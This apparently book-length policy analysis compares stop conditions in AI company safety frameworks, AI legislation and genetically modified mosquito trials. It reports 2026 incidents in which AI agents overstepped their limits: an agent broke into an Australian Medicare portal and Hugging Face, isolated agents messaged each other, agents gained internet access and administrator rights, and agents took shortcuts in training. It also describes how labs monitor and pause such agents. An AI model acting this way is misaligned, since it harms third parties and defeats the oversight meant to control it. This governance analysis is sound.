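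OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Detection had taken about eight weeks and notification another four. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

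The email went to a public tips inbox that the agency's staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, confirmed the flaw on the 15th and took the portal offline that evening. The flaw had been open to anyone else who found it for almost three months. The agency's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that a government investigation would examine why.

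The failure in this case was easy to define but went unnoticed. Recognizing that the agent shouldn't have broken into a government server didn't require a subtle theory of its goals. The evidence was in OpenAI's records from the first day, but nobody had looked at it.

### Failures that were plain once seen

In a shorter account of the July incident, OpenAI lists what its models did wrong: they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. All of these could have been listed as stop conditions in April, and they are even easier to state than Oxitec's rule about modified females because they don't require a laboratory test.

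| Event that could end a run | Early instance | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents meant to be isolated exchange messages | 12 May | Some, because a note can look like an ordinary file |
| An agent in an isolated test reaches the internet | 26 May | Very little |
| An agent enters another organisation's systems without permission | 18 June | Very little |
| An agent obtains administrator rights that nobody gave it | 26 June | Very little |
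| An agent takes a shortcut to the answer | Throughout training | A great deal |

If OpenAI had been bound to stop at the first forbidden internet connection, it would have ended the run when its own team observed one around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The halt might also have protected the Medicare portal if it had extended to the agent there, which was working on an unrelated task. OpenAI paused some of its training after these incidents, but it had enough information for a much earlier and less disruptive pause.

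A threshold of one would still be too strict for some of these events. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed at a roughly constant rate through one training run, so a rule against any such message might have ended the run near its start. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply over the same period. A limit on those cases would have been more useful, with a trend trigger as a backup.

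Shortcuts are the hardest failures to list, but a developer can reduce disagreement over what counts as one by stating for each test which sources an agent may consult. Finding the answer in an earlier version of a project isn't cheating if the instructions allow the agent to read it. If they forbid it, the agent commits a breach the first time it opens that version, and to detect this the monitor needs only a record of which files the agent opened.

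## Stop conditions in AI company policies and AI law

The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in were actions by agents, such as opening a forbidden internet connection, but AI companies have mostly tied their stop conditions to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that 12 companies had published by December of that year. Nine of the policies set conditions for holding back a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Six set both, and Cohere's sets neither.

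### What the companies promise

A typical policy requires a halt if the company finds that a model has reached a capability threshold and that its safeguards for that model are inadequate. Microsoft, for example, promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Companies make both findings themselves, so a model can become much more dangerous without triggering a halt if its developer is satisfied with the safeguards. This has some logic, since laboratories study deadly viruses safely behind good barriers. Oxitec, by contrast, had to stop if it found a single modified female, even if it was confident that insecticide would kill the rest.

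Company policies differ in how firmly they commit to stopping. Meta promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk, and to pause while it investigates. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, will pause work on a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. NVIDIA refers only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Google DeepMind gives examples of when a model's risk is acceptable for further development, and only implies that it would otherwise stop.

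Most of the thresholds are described in words. One of Anthropic's was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Microsoft defends such descriptions, arguing that they leave room for judgement while methods of assessment are still new. Elon Musk's company xAI uses numbers instead, and will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the results could check whether a model meets these criteria, but a numerical threshold can still be lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would meet the one for honesty.

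Magic, a company that builds coding models, has a policy of halting development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready. This clause is unusual because most stop conditions depend on already having a way to detect the danger.

Anthropic's policy, in the version METR examined, came close to having all six elements. It grouped safeguards into levels, the third of which, ASL-3, included stronger security against theft. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, Anthropic would compare a model's capabilities with those of any model that already needed ASL-3 security. If they were comparable or greater and that security wasn't in place, the company would pause training until it had implemented the security and established it was sufficient. The chief executive and another senior officer could approve interim measures instead,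 but only if these gave the same level of assurance.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and loosened its terms before dropping the pledge to pause. The original version promised to define ASL-4, the next level, by the time a model needed ASL-3. In May 2025, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported, the company released Claude 4 Opus under ASL-3 protections without having fully defined ASL-4. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised, which were meant to show when a model was getting close to those thresholds.

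In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause with version 3.0 of its policy. Semafor describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" that would stop training past a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic replaced it with more flexible responses. According to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reposted a news report, the company now relies on "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and grades its own progress towards them. Outsiders can still compare its progress with its goals, but missing a goal doesn't oblige the company to stop anything.

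The company's main reason was competition. One executive told TIME magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote against "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The argument has force, because if one company stops and its rivals don't, the dangerous model still gets built, perhaps by a less careful developer.

The essay *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, on the forum LessWrong, replies that this ignores how a pause might affect everyone else. Its example is Mythos, an Anthropic model whose strong hacking abilities led the head of Germany's information security agency to call for a national AI safety institute. The example shows that officials respond to an alarming model, but not that they would respond to a company that stopped work. It is still reasonable to guess that they would, since a pause by a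 leading developer would be hard to ignore.

Competition also doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the whole trigger. It could have made the rule depend on its rivals, for example by promising to stop at a given threshold if its two largest competitors had made the same promise. Outsiders could check such a pledge. The withdrawal fits the usual argument for fixing conditions early, which is that a company will find its own rule less reasonable as it stands to lose more by obeying it. It would also fit a company that had honestly learned that its rule was bad, and the reasons Anthropic gave publicly don't show which explanation is right.

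### OpenAI's Critical threshold and 30-minute rule

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

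Taken literally, that halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't built any. Another passage in the policy requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI probably didn't intend the literal reading. Even so, a restart condition should be worded to rule that reading out.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written to meet legal requirements, explains how the company decides that a model has reached a threshold. The company sets performance levels on tests in advance, then combines the results with other evidence in a "holistic judgment". A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. Because of this uncertainty, the company has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold when it could not show otherwise. The chief executive, or someone the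 chief executive names, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

The threshold came into use on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out makes the threshold much stricter than its wording. The EMA does something similar when it counts any reaction "at least possibly related" to a drug.

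OpenAI's newer rule for flagged activity is triggered by conduct. OpenAI announced it on 18 August in the post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The safety, security and research teams are paged, and if they cannot conclusively rule out a real violation within 30 minutes, they "are expected to pause the activity". The post describes no automatic cut-off, so people have to stop the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the rule in more absolute terms, reporting that a flagged process is "immediately halted" if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

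In the same post, OpenAI sets a separate target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after detection. That would have been quick enough in July, when the attack on Hugging Face lasted days, but an agent can copy a stolen password in seconds.

Monitoring starts with detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Monitoring is required for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

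| Element | Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | OpenAI's Critical threshold | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Capabilities of a model in pretraining | Capabilities of a model in development | Likely breach of a critical security boundary |
| Threshold | Comparable to a model that needs ASL-3 security | A description in words | Staff cannot rule out a real breach in 30 minutes |
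| Way of observing | Comparison of capabilities during pretraining | Tests, experts and overall judgement | Automatic monitoring of reasoning and actions |
| Required action | Pause training if the security is missing | Halt further development | Pause the activity |
| Deciding party | Anthropic | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety, security and research teams |
| Restart condition | Security in place and sufficient | Adequate safeguards specified | None in the post |

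The 30-minute rule shortens the time to decide more than the other two do, because staff pause the run when they are unsure. On 27 June, staff had traced an alert to a test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, finding the cause would not have been enough to let it continue, since the alert was real. But a team that pauses a run also needs to know who may restart it and on what evidence.

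### What caused the halts of 2026

AI companies halted work several times in 2026, so it is possible to ask how often a written condition was responsible.

The clearest case is Astra. OpenAI slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements had to pause, but some Astra training and evaluations continued because they met the new requirements. Even this response was milder than the policy's wording, which is "halt further development".

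OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The Hugging Face incident is a likelier cause than the framework's Critical threshold, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests the threshold was the cause by mentioning the commitment to pause at Critical. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. However, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face incident specifically. Immediately after the incident, it had also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed them one by one.

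As a third measure, unrelated to either threshold, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down*, that the reason was "various degrees of misalignment". Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The halting clause in the Preparedness Framework depends on capability, so misaligned behaviour alone could not have triggered it. OpenAI admitted in its August post that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

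OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The 30-minute rule covers events like this, so a fixed condition may have contributed to stopping the affected run. Later that month the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to concerns among OpenAI researchers about unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a finished product because staff objected shows caution, but no published threshold is known to have required it.

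In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported Anthropic's own pauses. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old work. These criteria are a restart condition, though they were written after the halt and applied to staff instead of a model.

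On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, moving the start of the next model's pretraining from November to January. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, he denied that an incident, or a credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it also moved over 100 more employees to safety projects and had raised the standards it must meet before training.

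Raising those standards makes the delay an entry criterion for a stage that had not begun. It would be a good criterion if outsiders could tell when Anthropic had met it. But the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and outsiders can't measure its satisfaction. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents his company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

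The delay is hard to reconcile with the reasons for dropping the pause pledge nine months earlier. Anthropic was able to slow down on its own for at least six weeks while Google kept releasing models. The company seems to have rejected only the obligation to do so. Investors didn't obviously punish the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day proves little, but the rise gives no support to the idea that a listed company cannot afford to pause.

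On a Friday in June, the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, officials had learned from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. They phoned Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, but he did not persuade them. The suspension was discretionary, like the order in Burkina Faso. It took effect within hours, and Anthropic's staff had to fly to Washington to find out how to end it.

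| Halt in 2026 | Reason given or reported | Did a condition fixed beforehand require it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House shuts down two Claude models | Jailbreak of Fable | No, discretionary |
| OpenAI stops some research runs | Hugging Face incident | None known |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | Possible Critical capability | Yes, but only part of the work stopped |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks | Time to strengthen security and monitoring | Probably not |
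| OpenAI holds its largest run | Misalignment | None known |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Unauthorised actions by Claude | None known |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | Agent got around internet restrictions | Possibly, for the affected run |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | None known |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Higher safety standard | No, by its own account |

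Only one of nine halts clearly followed from a written condition. This is partly to the companies' credit, since they stopped more often than their policies required. It also means the public learned what would make a company stop work only after the work had stopped. The count leaves out any cases where a company saw something equally worrying and carried on.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 gives company policies some legal force. A large developer of frontier models must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The developer doesn't have to include a commitment to halt, but if it does, ignoring that commitment would break the law.

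That gives a company good reason to keep firm promises out of the document it submits under the law. For California, OpenAI submits its Frontier Governance Framework. Under that document's section on mitigation, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The instruction to halt development at Critical isn't in that section but in a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, which by OpenAI's own account sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for SB 53, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that it made one submission for the law and another "for real". A legislature could remove the incentive by specifying what a framework has to contain. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball moves in that direction by defining a safety framework as one that includes "criteria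 for pausing training or deployment".

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to a stop condition. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, the company must make them acceptable "prior to proceeding".

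This works as an entry criterion that applies again at every stage, so a model should not advance if evidence is missing. The weakness is that the signatory both draws up the tiers and decides what is acceptable. OpenAI's version usefully adds that when the company accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons "may no longer hold". If the company published those conditions and promised to stop when one occurred, they would be stop conditions in the full sense.

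The EU's AI Act has a more conventional rule, but it covers a different activity, which is testing high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people before the systems are sold. As adopted in 2024, before the 2026 amendments, Article 60 limits such a test to six months, with one possible six-month extension. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and act immediately to mitigate it. If the company can't mitigate it, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. The company must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system.

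Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The rule is therefore triggered by harm, whereas the release permits for mosquitoes and cotton set automatic halts for signs of spread and none for harm. Waiting for harm may be acceptable with a screening tool, because the Act requires that people can reverse or disregard the tool's decisions during the test. Harm would be a poor trigger for halting a test of an agent that can break into a hospital's computers.

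Other articles let authorities decide whether to stop a test or require companies to report incidents. Article 76 allows an authority to suspend or end a real-world test after a serious incident, or if it has grounds to think the company is breaking the conditions. Article 57 gives authorities a similar power over regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under supervision, if risks cannot be effectively mitigated. Article 73 generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

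*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares reporting deadlines. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, while the deadlines in SB 53 and the EU code depend on severity. Such deadlines can let an authority learn of a failure sooner. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 72 hours of documenting the Medicare breach on 12 August, the government would have learned of it almost four weeks earlier.

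A federal executive order provides for a government preview of new models, lasting up to 30 days, before release. A leaked draft had set the limit at 90 days. The order creates no licensing system. One critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* worries that the thresholds for review may be classified. Most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. Secrecy may keep adversaries from learning which abilities worry the government most, but developers could not plan to stop at thresholds they weren't allowed to know.

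### Graded shutdown and safety thresholds

After the summer's incidents, American lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat (Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)). His proposal concerns graded shutdown. An official who can first order a company to cut a model's internet access will act sooner than one whose only choice is to switch the model off for millions of users. The White House's action in June shows the drawback of having only one crude option.

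A switch supplies only the action that a stop condition requires. Each grade also needs its own indicator and threshold, someone to decide, and terms for stepping back down. Without these, the bill would make discretionary suspension easier but no more predictable. The bill would also have to address stolen copies of a model, since an order to the developer cannot switch them off.

The most developed proposal is in Amodei's November essay, which sets out five principles for federal legislation. They cover risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on AI that improves itself, and safety thresholds. Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

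The thresholds would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The company policies use the same two-part trigger, but here the company would no longer judge its own safeguards. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how much depends on who decides. Under OpenAI's proposal for regulation, an evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas under an earlier framework from Anthropic, the government could block or reverse one.

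Setting the values will be hard. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol supports his claim, since the results ranged from 11 to over 270 hours. Any figure written into a statute may also go out of date, as LawAI, a legal research institute, warned about thresholds based on training computing power. Leaving the values to an agency makes updating easier, but then developers can learn very little from the law itself about when they must stop.

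Amodei's other new proposal is that a much more capable new model wait 60 to 90 days before it helps develop the next frontier model. The wait could be extended, and it would not apply to safety work. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI builds its successor without human involvement, and that successor builds the next. Amodei believes current models can't do this but may be able to soon.

If a developer needs T days to build a successor and must then wait W days before using it, it can produce at most 365 / (T + W) generations in a year. Better AI may shrink T almost to nothing, but the total can never exceed 365 / W. That limit is about six generations a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which would allow 26.

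The wait also gives people time to find faults. Suppose a new model does something alarming at random, once every 30 days on average, and monitoring always detects it. The chance of detecting it at least once in W days is 1 − e^(−W/30), or 37% in 14 days, 86% in 60 and 95% in 90. The chance would be lower for a model that hides its faults, and a longer wait might not help.

A waiting period is a limit, not a stop condition, so it slows every developer whether or not the monitoring works. The waiting period would be more useful if the law also listed observations that automatically extend it, such as an attempt by the new model to disable its monitor. The law would also need to define "much more capable" tightly, because a developer could otherwise release a series of small upgrades that each fall just short of that threshold.

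Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan makes the regulator a single point of failure, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials with power over it (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, fears that the conditions for approval would start with guardrails against cyber weapons and that successive administrations would widen them to require answers that agree with federal policy. Published stop conditions would partly address this concern, because a company could show a court that no listed event had occurred.

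Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece from a conservative website, claims that the evaluators would come from a circle of institutions with personal and financial ties to Anthropic. It also says that Anthropic and its associates control these institutions, which is a much stronger claim. Still, conflicts of interest matter for the same reason they did at Penn, and a law could require evaluators to disclose them and could bar serious ones. Thezvi, who supports much of the plan, worries instead about enforcement, because companies could write risk assessments that meet the letter of the rules but not their purpose, and tests would achieve little unless a bad result had consequences.

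### A permanent ban

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, which Casar describes as a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

The case for a ban resembles the argument of Cohen and colleagues that no test of such a system is both safe and informative, so the rule has to apply before anyone builds one. A permanent ban needs no restart condition, but it does need an indicator that inspectors can check before the forbidden system exists. Inspectors would learn that a system was "too powerful to control" only after someone had built it. A workable ban would have to use something visible sooner, such as the computing power in a training run or a set of abilities just below the dangerous level.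 It would then forbid some harmless systems and could miss a dangerous one that needed less computing power than expected.

Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. The concern about rival states applies less to an international ban that inspectors could enforce than to a ban in America alone. The benefits are a weaker objection if lawmakers can define the ban narrowly, since medicine may not need a system that nobody can control.

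His remaining reason is that safe development is possible, and he promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This stop condition has a clear action but no restart terms. Its indicator is what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody outside the company could tell when they had reached the threshold.

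## Failures that nobody listed, and approvals that lapse without evidence

Anthropic's promise to stop if its leaders change their minds about safety is vague, but it covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A list of precise triggers does not, which is the strongest objection to relying on one:

1. A list covers only the failures that its drafters foresaw.
2. The worst failures of new organisms and technologies are often unforeseen.
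3. People take an untriggered list as a sign that the trial is safe.

If all of this is true, a list reassures people most where it protects them least.

### How well the premises hold

A stop condition fixed in advance can catch failures with unforeseen causes, because it can specify an outcome and leave the cause open. Oxitec had to end its Florida releases if it found even one modified female, whether she had survived because of tetracycline, a mutation or something that nobody at EPA had imagined. But a condition like this misses outcomes that nobody imagined. If the mosquitoes had harmed the bats that eat them, the mosquito traps would not have detected it.

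The claim that the worst failures are usually unforeseen is hard to test, partly because the people responsible for a failure have a reason to call it unforeseeable. Two cases don't support it. Researchers knew that insects could spread the virus on Wardang Island, and Cuadrilla's plan for Preston New Road had a procedure for tremors after pumping, which is when the strongest one happened. However, investigators only report on failures that someone has recognised, so they may never report on an effect that nobody thought to measure.

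A trial that triggers none of the listed stop conditions is less reassuring for a new product than for a familiar one. Suppose a regulator thinks a new product has a 10% chance of a listed failure, which monitoring would detect 95% of the time, and a 10% chance of an unlisted one, which monitoring would never detect. After a clean trial, the chance of a listed failure falls to about 0.6%, while the chance of an unlisted one rises slightly to 11%. An official who considers only the listed failures will put the remaining risk at about a twentieth of its true size. For a familiar product with a 1% chance of an unlisted failure, the total remaining risk after the same trial would be under 2%.

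### Foreign genes in Jacobina

Oxitec's earlier mosquito, OX513A, is a common example of a failure that nobody listed. Its lethal gene works on both sexes. Evans, Kotsakiozi and colleagues (2019), in *Transgenic Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes Transfer Genes into a Natural Population*, studied its release in Jacobina, a Brazilian city of about 75,000 people surrounded by dry scrub where the species cannot breed. Staff released about 450,000 males a week for 27 months from June 2013. If all their offspring had died, the local population would have shrunk without changing genetically.

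Laboratory work had shown that 3–4% of the offspring survive to adulthood, though nobody knew whether they could breed. A survivor that does breed passes the lethal gene to half its young. The other half inherit neither that gene nor the fluorescent marker beside it, but they do inherit some of the strain's other DNA, which comes from Cuban and Mexican mosquitoes. Evans and colleagues looked for this DNA in nearly 350 larvae that didn't glow. They counted a larva as mixed if more than 2% of its ancestry came from the release strain, the highest value they had found in 152 larvae collected before the releases.

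| Neighbourhood | Mixed larvae after 6 months | After 12 months | After 27–30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catuaba | 29 of 93 | 21 of 35 | 5 of 21 |
| Pedra Branca | 0 of 6 | 25 of 56 | 5 of 22 |
| Inocoop | – | 23 of 44 | 5 of 26 |
| Centro (no releases) | 0 of 16 | 4 of 14 | 0 of 7 |

In the three neighbourhoods with releases, the share of larvae with mixed ancestry fell from 51% after a year to 22% in the last samples. A stricter cut-off of 4% foreign ancestry, the highest value in Centro after releases began, lowers the results to between about 5% and 30%. Most mixed larvae had little foreign DNA, and none had more than 13%.

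The article drew objections soon after it appeared in *Scientific Reports*, and in March 2020 the journal's editors published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2020), a formal warning to readers. They said the title didn't make clear that every larva tested for foreign DNA lacked the inserted genes. Sampling had ended within weeks of the last release, so the data couldn't show whether the foreign DNA would persist. The article also suggested, without data, that mixing had probably made the local mosquitoes more robust. Its call for genetic monitoring could give the false impression that Brazil's regulator wasn't monitoring the releases.

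None of these concerns contradicts the main finding, that some DNA had passed into the local population. The authors disagreed about the rest. Some told the editors that they hadn't approved the final version, and six of the ten agreed with the expression of concern, while Evans and three others did not. A later review, *The Perpetual Vector Mosquito Threat and Its Eco-Friendly Nemeses*, still makes the stronger claim, presenting Jacobina as proof that such genes can spread and become "regionally established", though the study stopped sampling too early to prove this.

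### Whether Jacobina was a failure

Brazil's National Technical Commission on Biosafety approved OX513A for release throughout the country in April 2014. Paes de Andrade, Aragão and colleagues (2016), in *Use of transgenic Aedes aegypti in Brazil*, defend that decision and describe how the commission reached it. The commission listed possible hazards, including the survival of mosquitoes with the inserted gene and the spread of that gene. It considered only one plausible, survival in water with enough tetracycline, and thought even that unlikely.

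It attached two conditions to the approval. Oxitec had to periodically review the literature on tetracycline in potential breeding sites, and investigate whether a related mosquito, *Aedes albopictus*, moved into sites that the releases had cleared. The spread of the strain's other DNA wouldn't breach either condition. Paes de Andrade and colleagues don't mention a genetic criterion for the earlier experimental releases in Jacobina either. So the gene transfer wasn't a failure under any criterion they describe, although it contradicted the idea that the releases would leave the local population genetically unchanged.

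Nobody has shown that the gene transfer did any harm. In the laboratory, Evans and colleagues found no significant difference in how readily the release strain and Jacobina's original mosquitoes caught one strain each of dengue and Zika. They did not test other viruses or traits such as insecticide resistance. The transfer was also fairly predictable. If released males father 100,000 larvae and 3% survive, 3,000 hybrids reach adulthood, and only a few have to breed to pass genes into the local population.

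Jacobina is therefore poor evidence that the worst failures are unforeseen, but better evidence that a list can narrow what people look for. Because the regulator was worried about the inserted gene, the obvious way to monitor that gene was to count glowing larvae, and the mixed larvae didn't glow. Staff had collected the first mixed larvae by about December 2013, four months before the national approval, but Evans and colleagues didn't publish what was in the larvae's DNA until 2019.

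A plainer failure has received less attention. Evans and colleagues report that the releases became less effective after about 18 months and that the mosquito population returned to nearly its original size, possibly because wild females had begun to avoid the released males. Staff were already emptying egg traps every week, so checking the egg count against a simple threshold could have detected the rebound.

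### A trigger for anything unexpected

One reply to the objection is to add a trigger for "any unexpected effect". Lawyers would call this a standard rather than a rule. A rule, such as "one modified female", settles beforehand what counts. A standard uses a word such as "unexpected" or "unreasonable" and leaves someone to decide afterwards whether it applies. Standards take less work to draft than rules but more work each time someone applies them. EU law has a similarly broad trigger, which lets authorities suspend a release when new information changes the risk.

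Treating surprises as a reason to stop a trial reduces certainty more than people may expect. Suppose staff compare 50 measurements with their expectations every month, and each has a 1% chance of looking surprising when nothing is wrong. They will see at least one surprise in about 40% of months. If every surprise halts the trial, it will often stop when nothing is wrong. If staff may dismiss a surprise as unimportant, the operator can again interpret ambiguous results in its own favour.

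Broad triggers are also slow to act on when people disagree about whether they have been met. Evans and colleagues called for monitoring that would detect "un-anticipated" outcomes, but Oxitec could have answered that a strain with 3–4% survival was bound to leave some DNA behind. The journal took six months to publish its concerns, and the authors still disagreed. A regulator applying a catch-all trigger would have faced the same argument while the company kept releasing 450,000 males a week.

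A regulator can avoid much of this argument by asking the operator to write down its predictions. If Oxitec had predicted before the first release that no wild-looking larva would have more than 2% foreign ancestry, the first samples from Catuaba would have been unexpected by definition. A written prediction turns the standard into a rule without requiring anyone to foresee why the prediction might fail. However, it can't reveal an effect that nobody measures.

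Another option is for the broad trigger to require something milder than a halt, such as disclosure, because a mistaken halt can be expensive, while a mistaken report takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a disclosure policy that covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, an incident qualifies even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern. One of the first six reports describes a model that uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer, a failure few drafters would have listed in advance.

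Faster and shorter halts would also make broad triggers more practical. OpenAI reported in November that it can now cut off a research run's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Its September pause, after an agent got around network restrictions, lasted 11 days. Staff will be much more willing to act on a vague suspicion if they can restart within an hour than if they expect to lose 11 days.

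### Permission that runs out

The other reply is to reverse the default, so that an activity ends unless the operator shows that it is safe to continue. The simplest version is a permit that expires unless evidence supports its renewal. If a failure begins at a random point in the permit's term and only the renewal review would find it, the failure runs for an average of 12 months under a 24-month permit and three months under a six-month permit. But the shorter permit requires the operator and regulator to carry out four times as many reviews, and a review based only on the existing trap counts won't find failures that the traps didn't detect.

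A cap on scale, like other limits, limits harm even if nobody discovers the failure. If a drug harms one patient in 500 in a way that nobody anticipated, a cap of 1,000 patients limits the expected number of victims to two, compared with 200 among 100,000 patients. Amodei's proposed waiting period would similarly limit the pace of AI development. Caps protect much less against anything that multiplies or reaches far by itself. A gene drive could spread from a small release, and a single agent was enough to break into the Medicare portal.

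The condition for lifting the cap also matters. A schedule like the one for Monsanto's cotton expands permission even if nobody has learned anything, whereas the New Zealand salmon farms had to show good results before their cap was lifted, which fully reverses the default.

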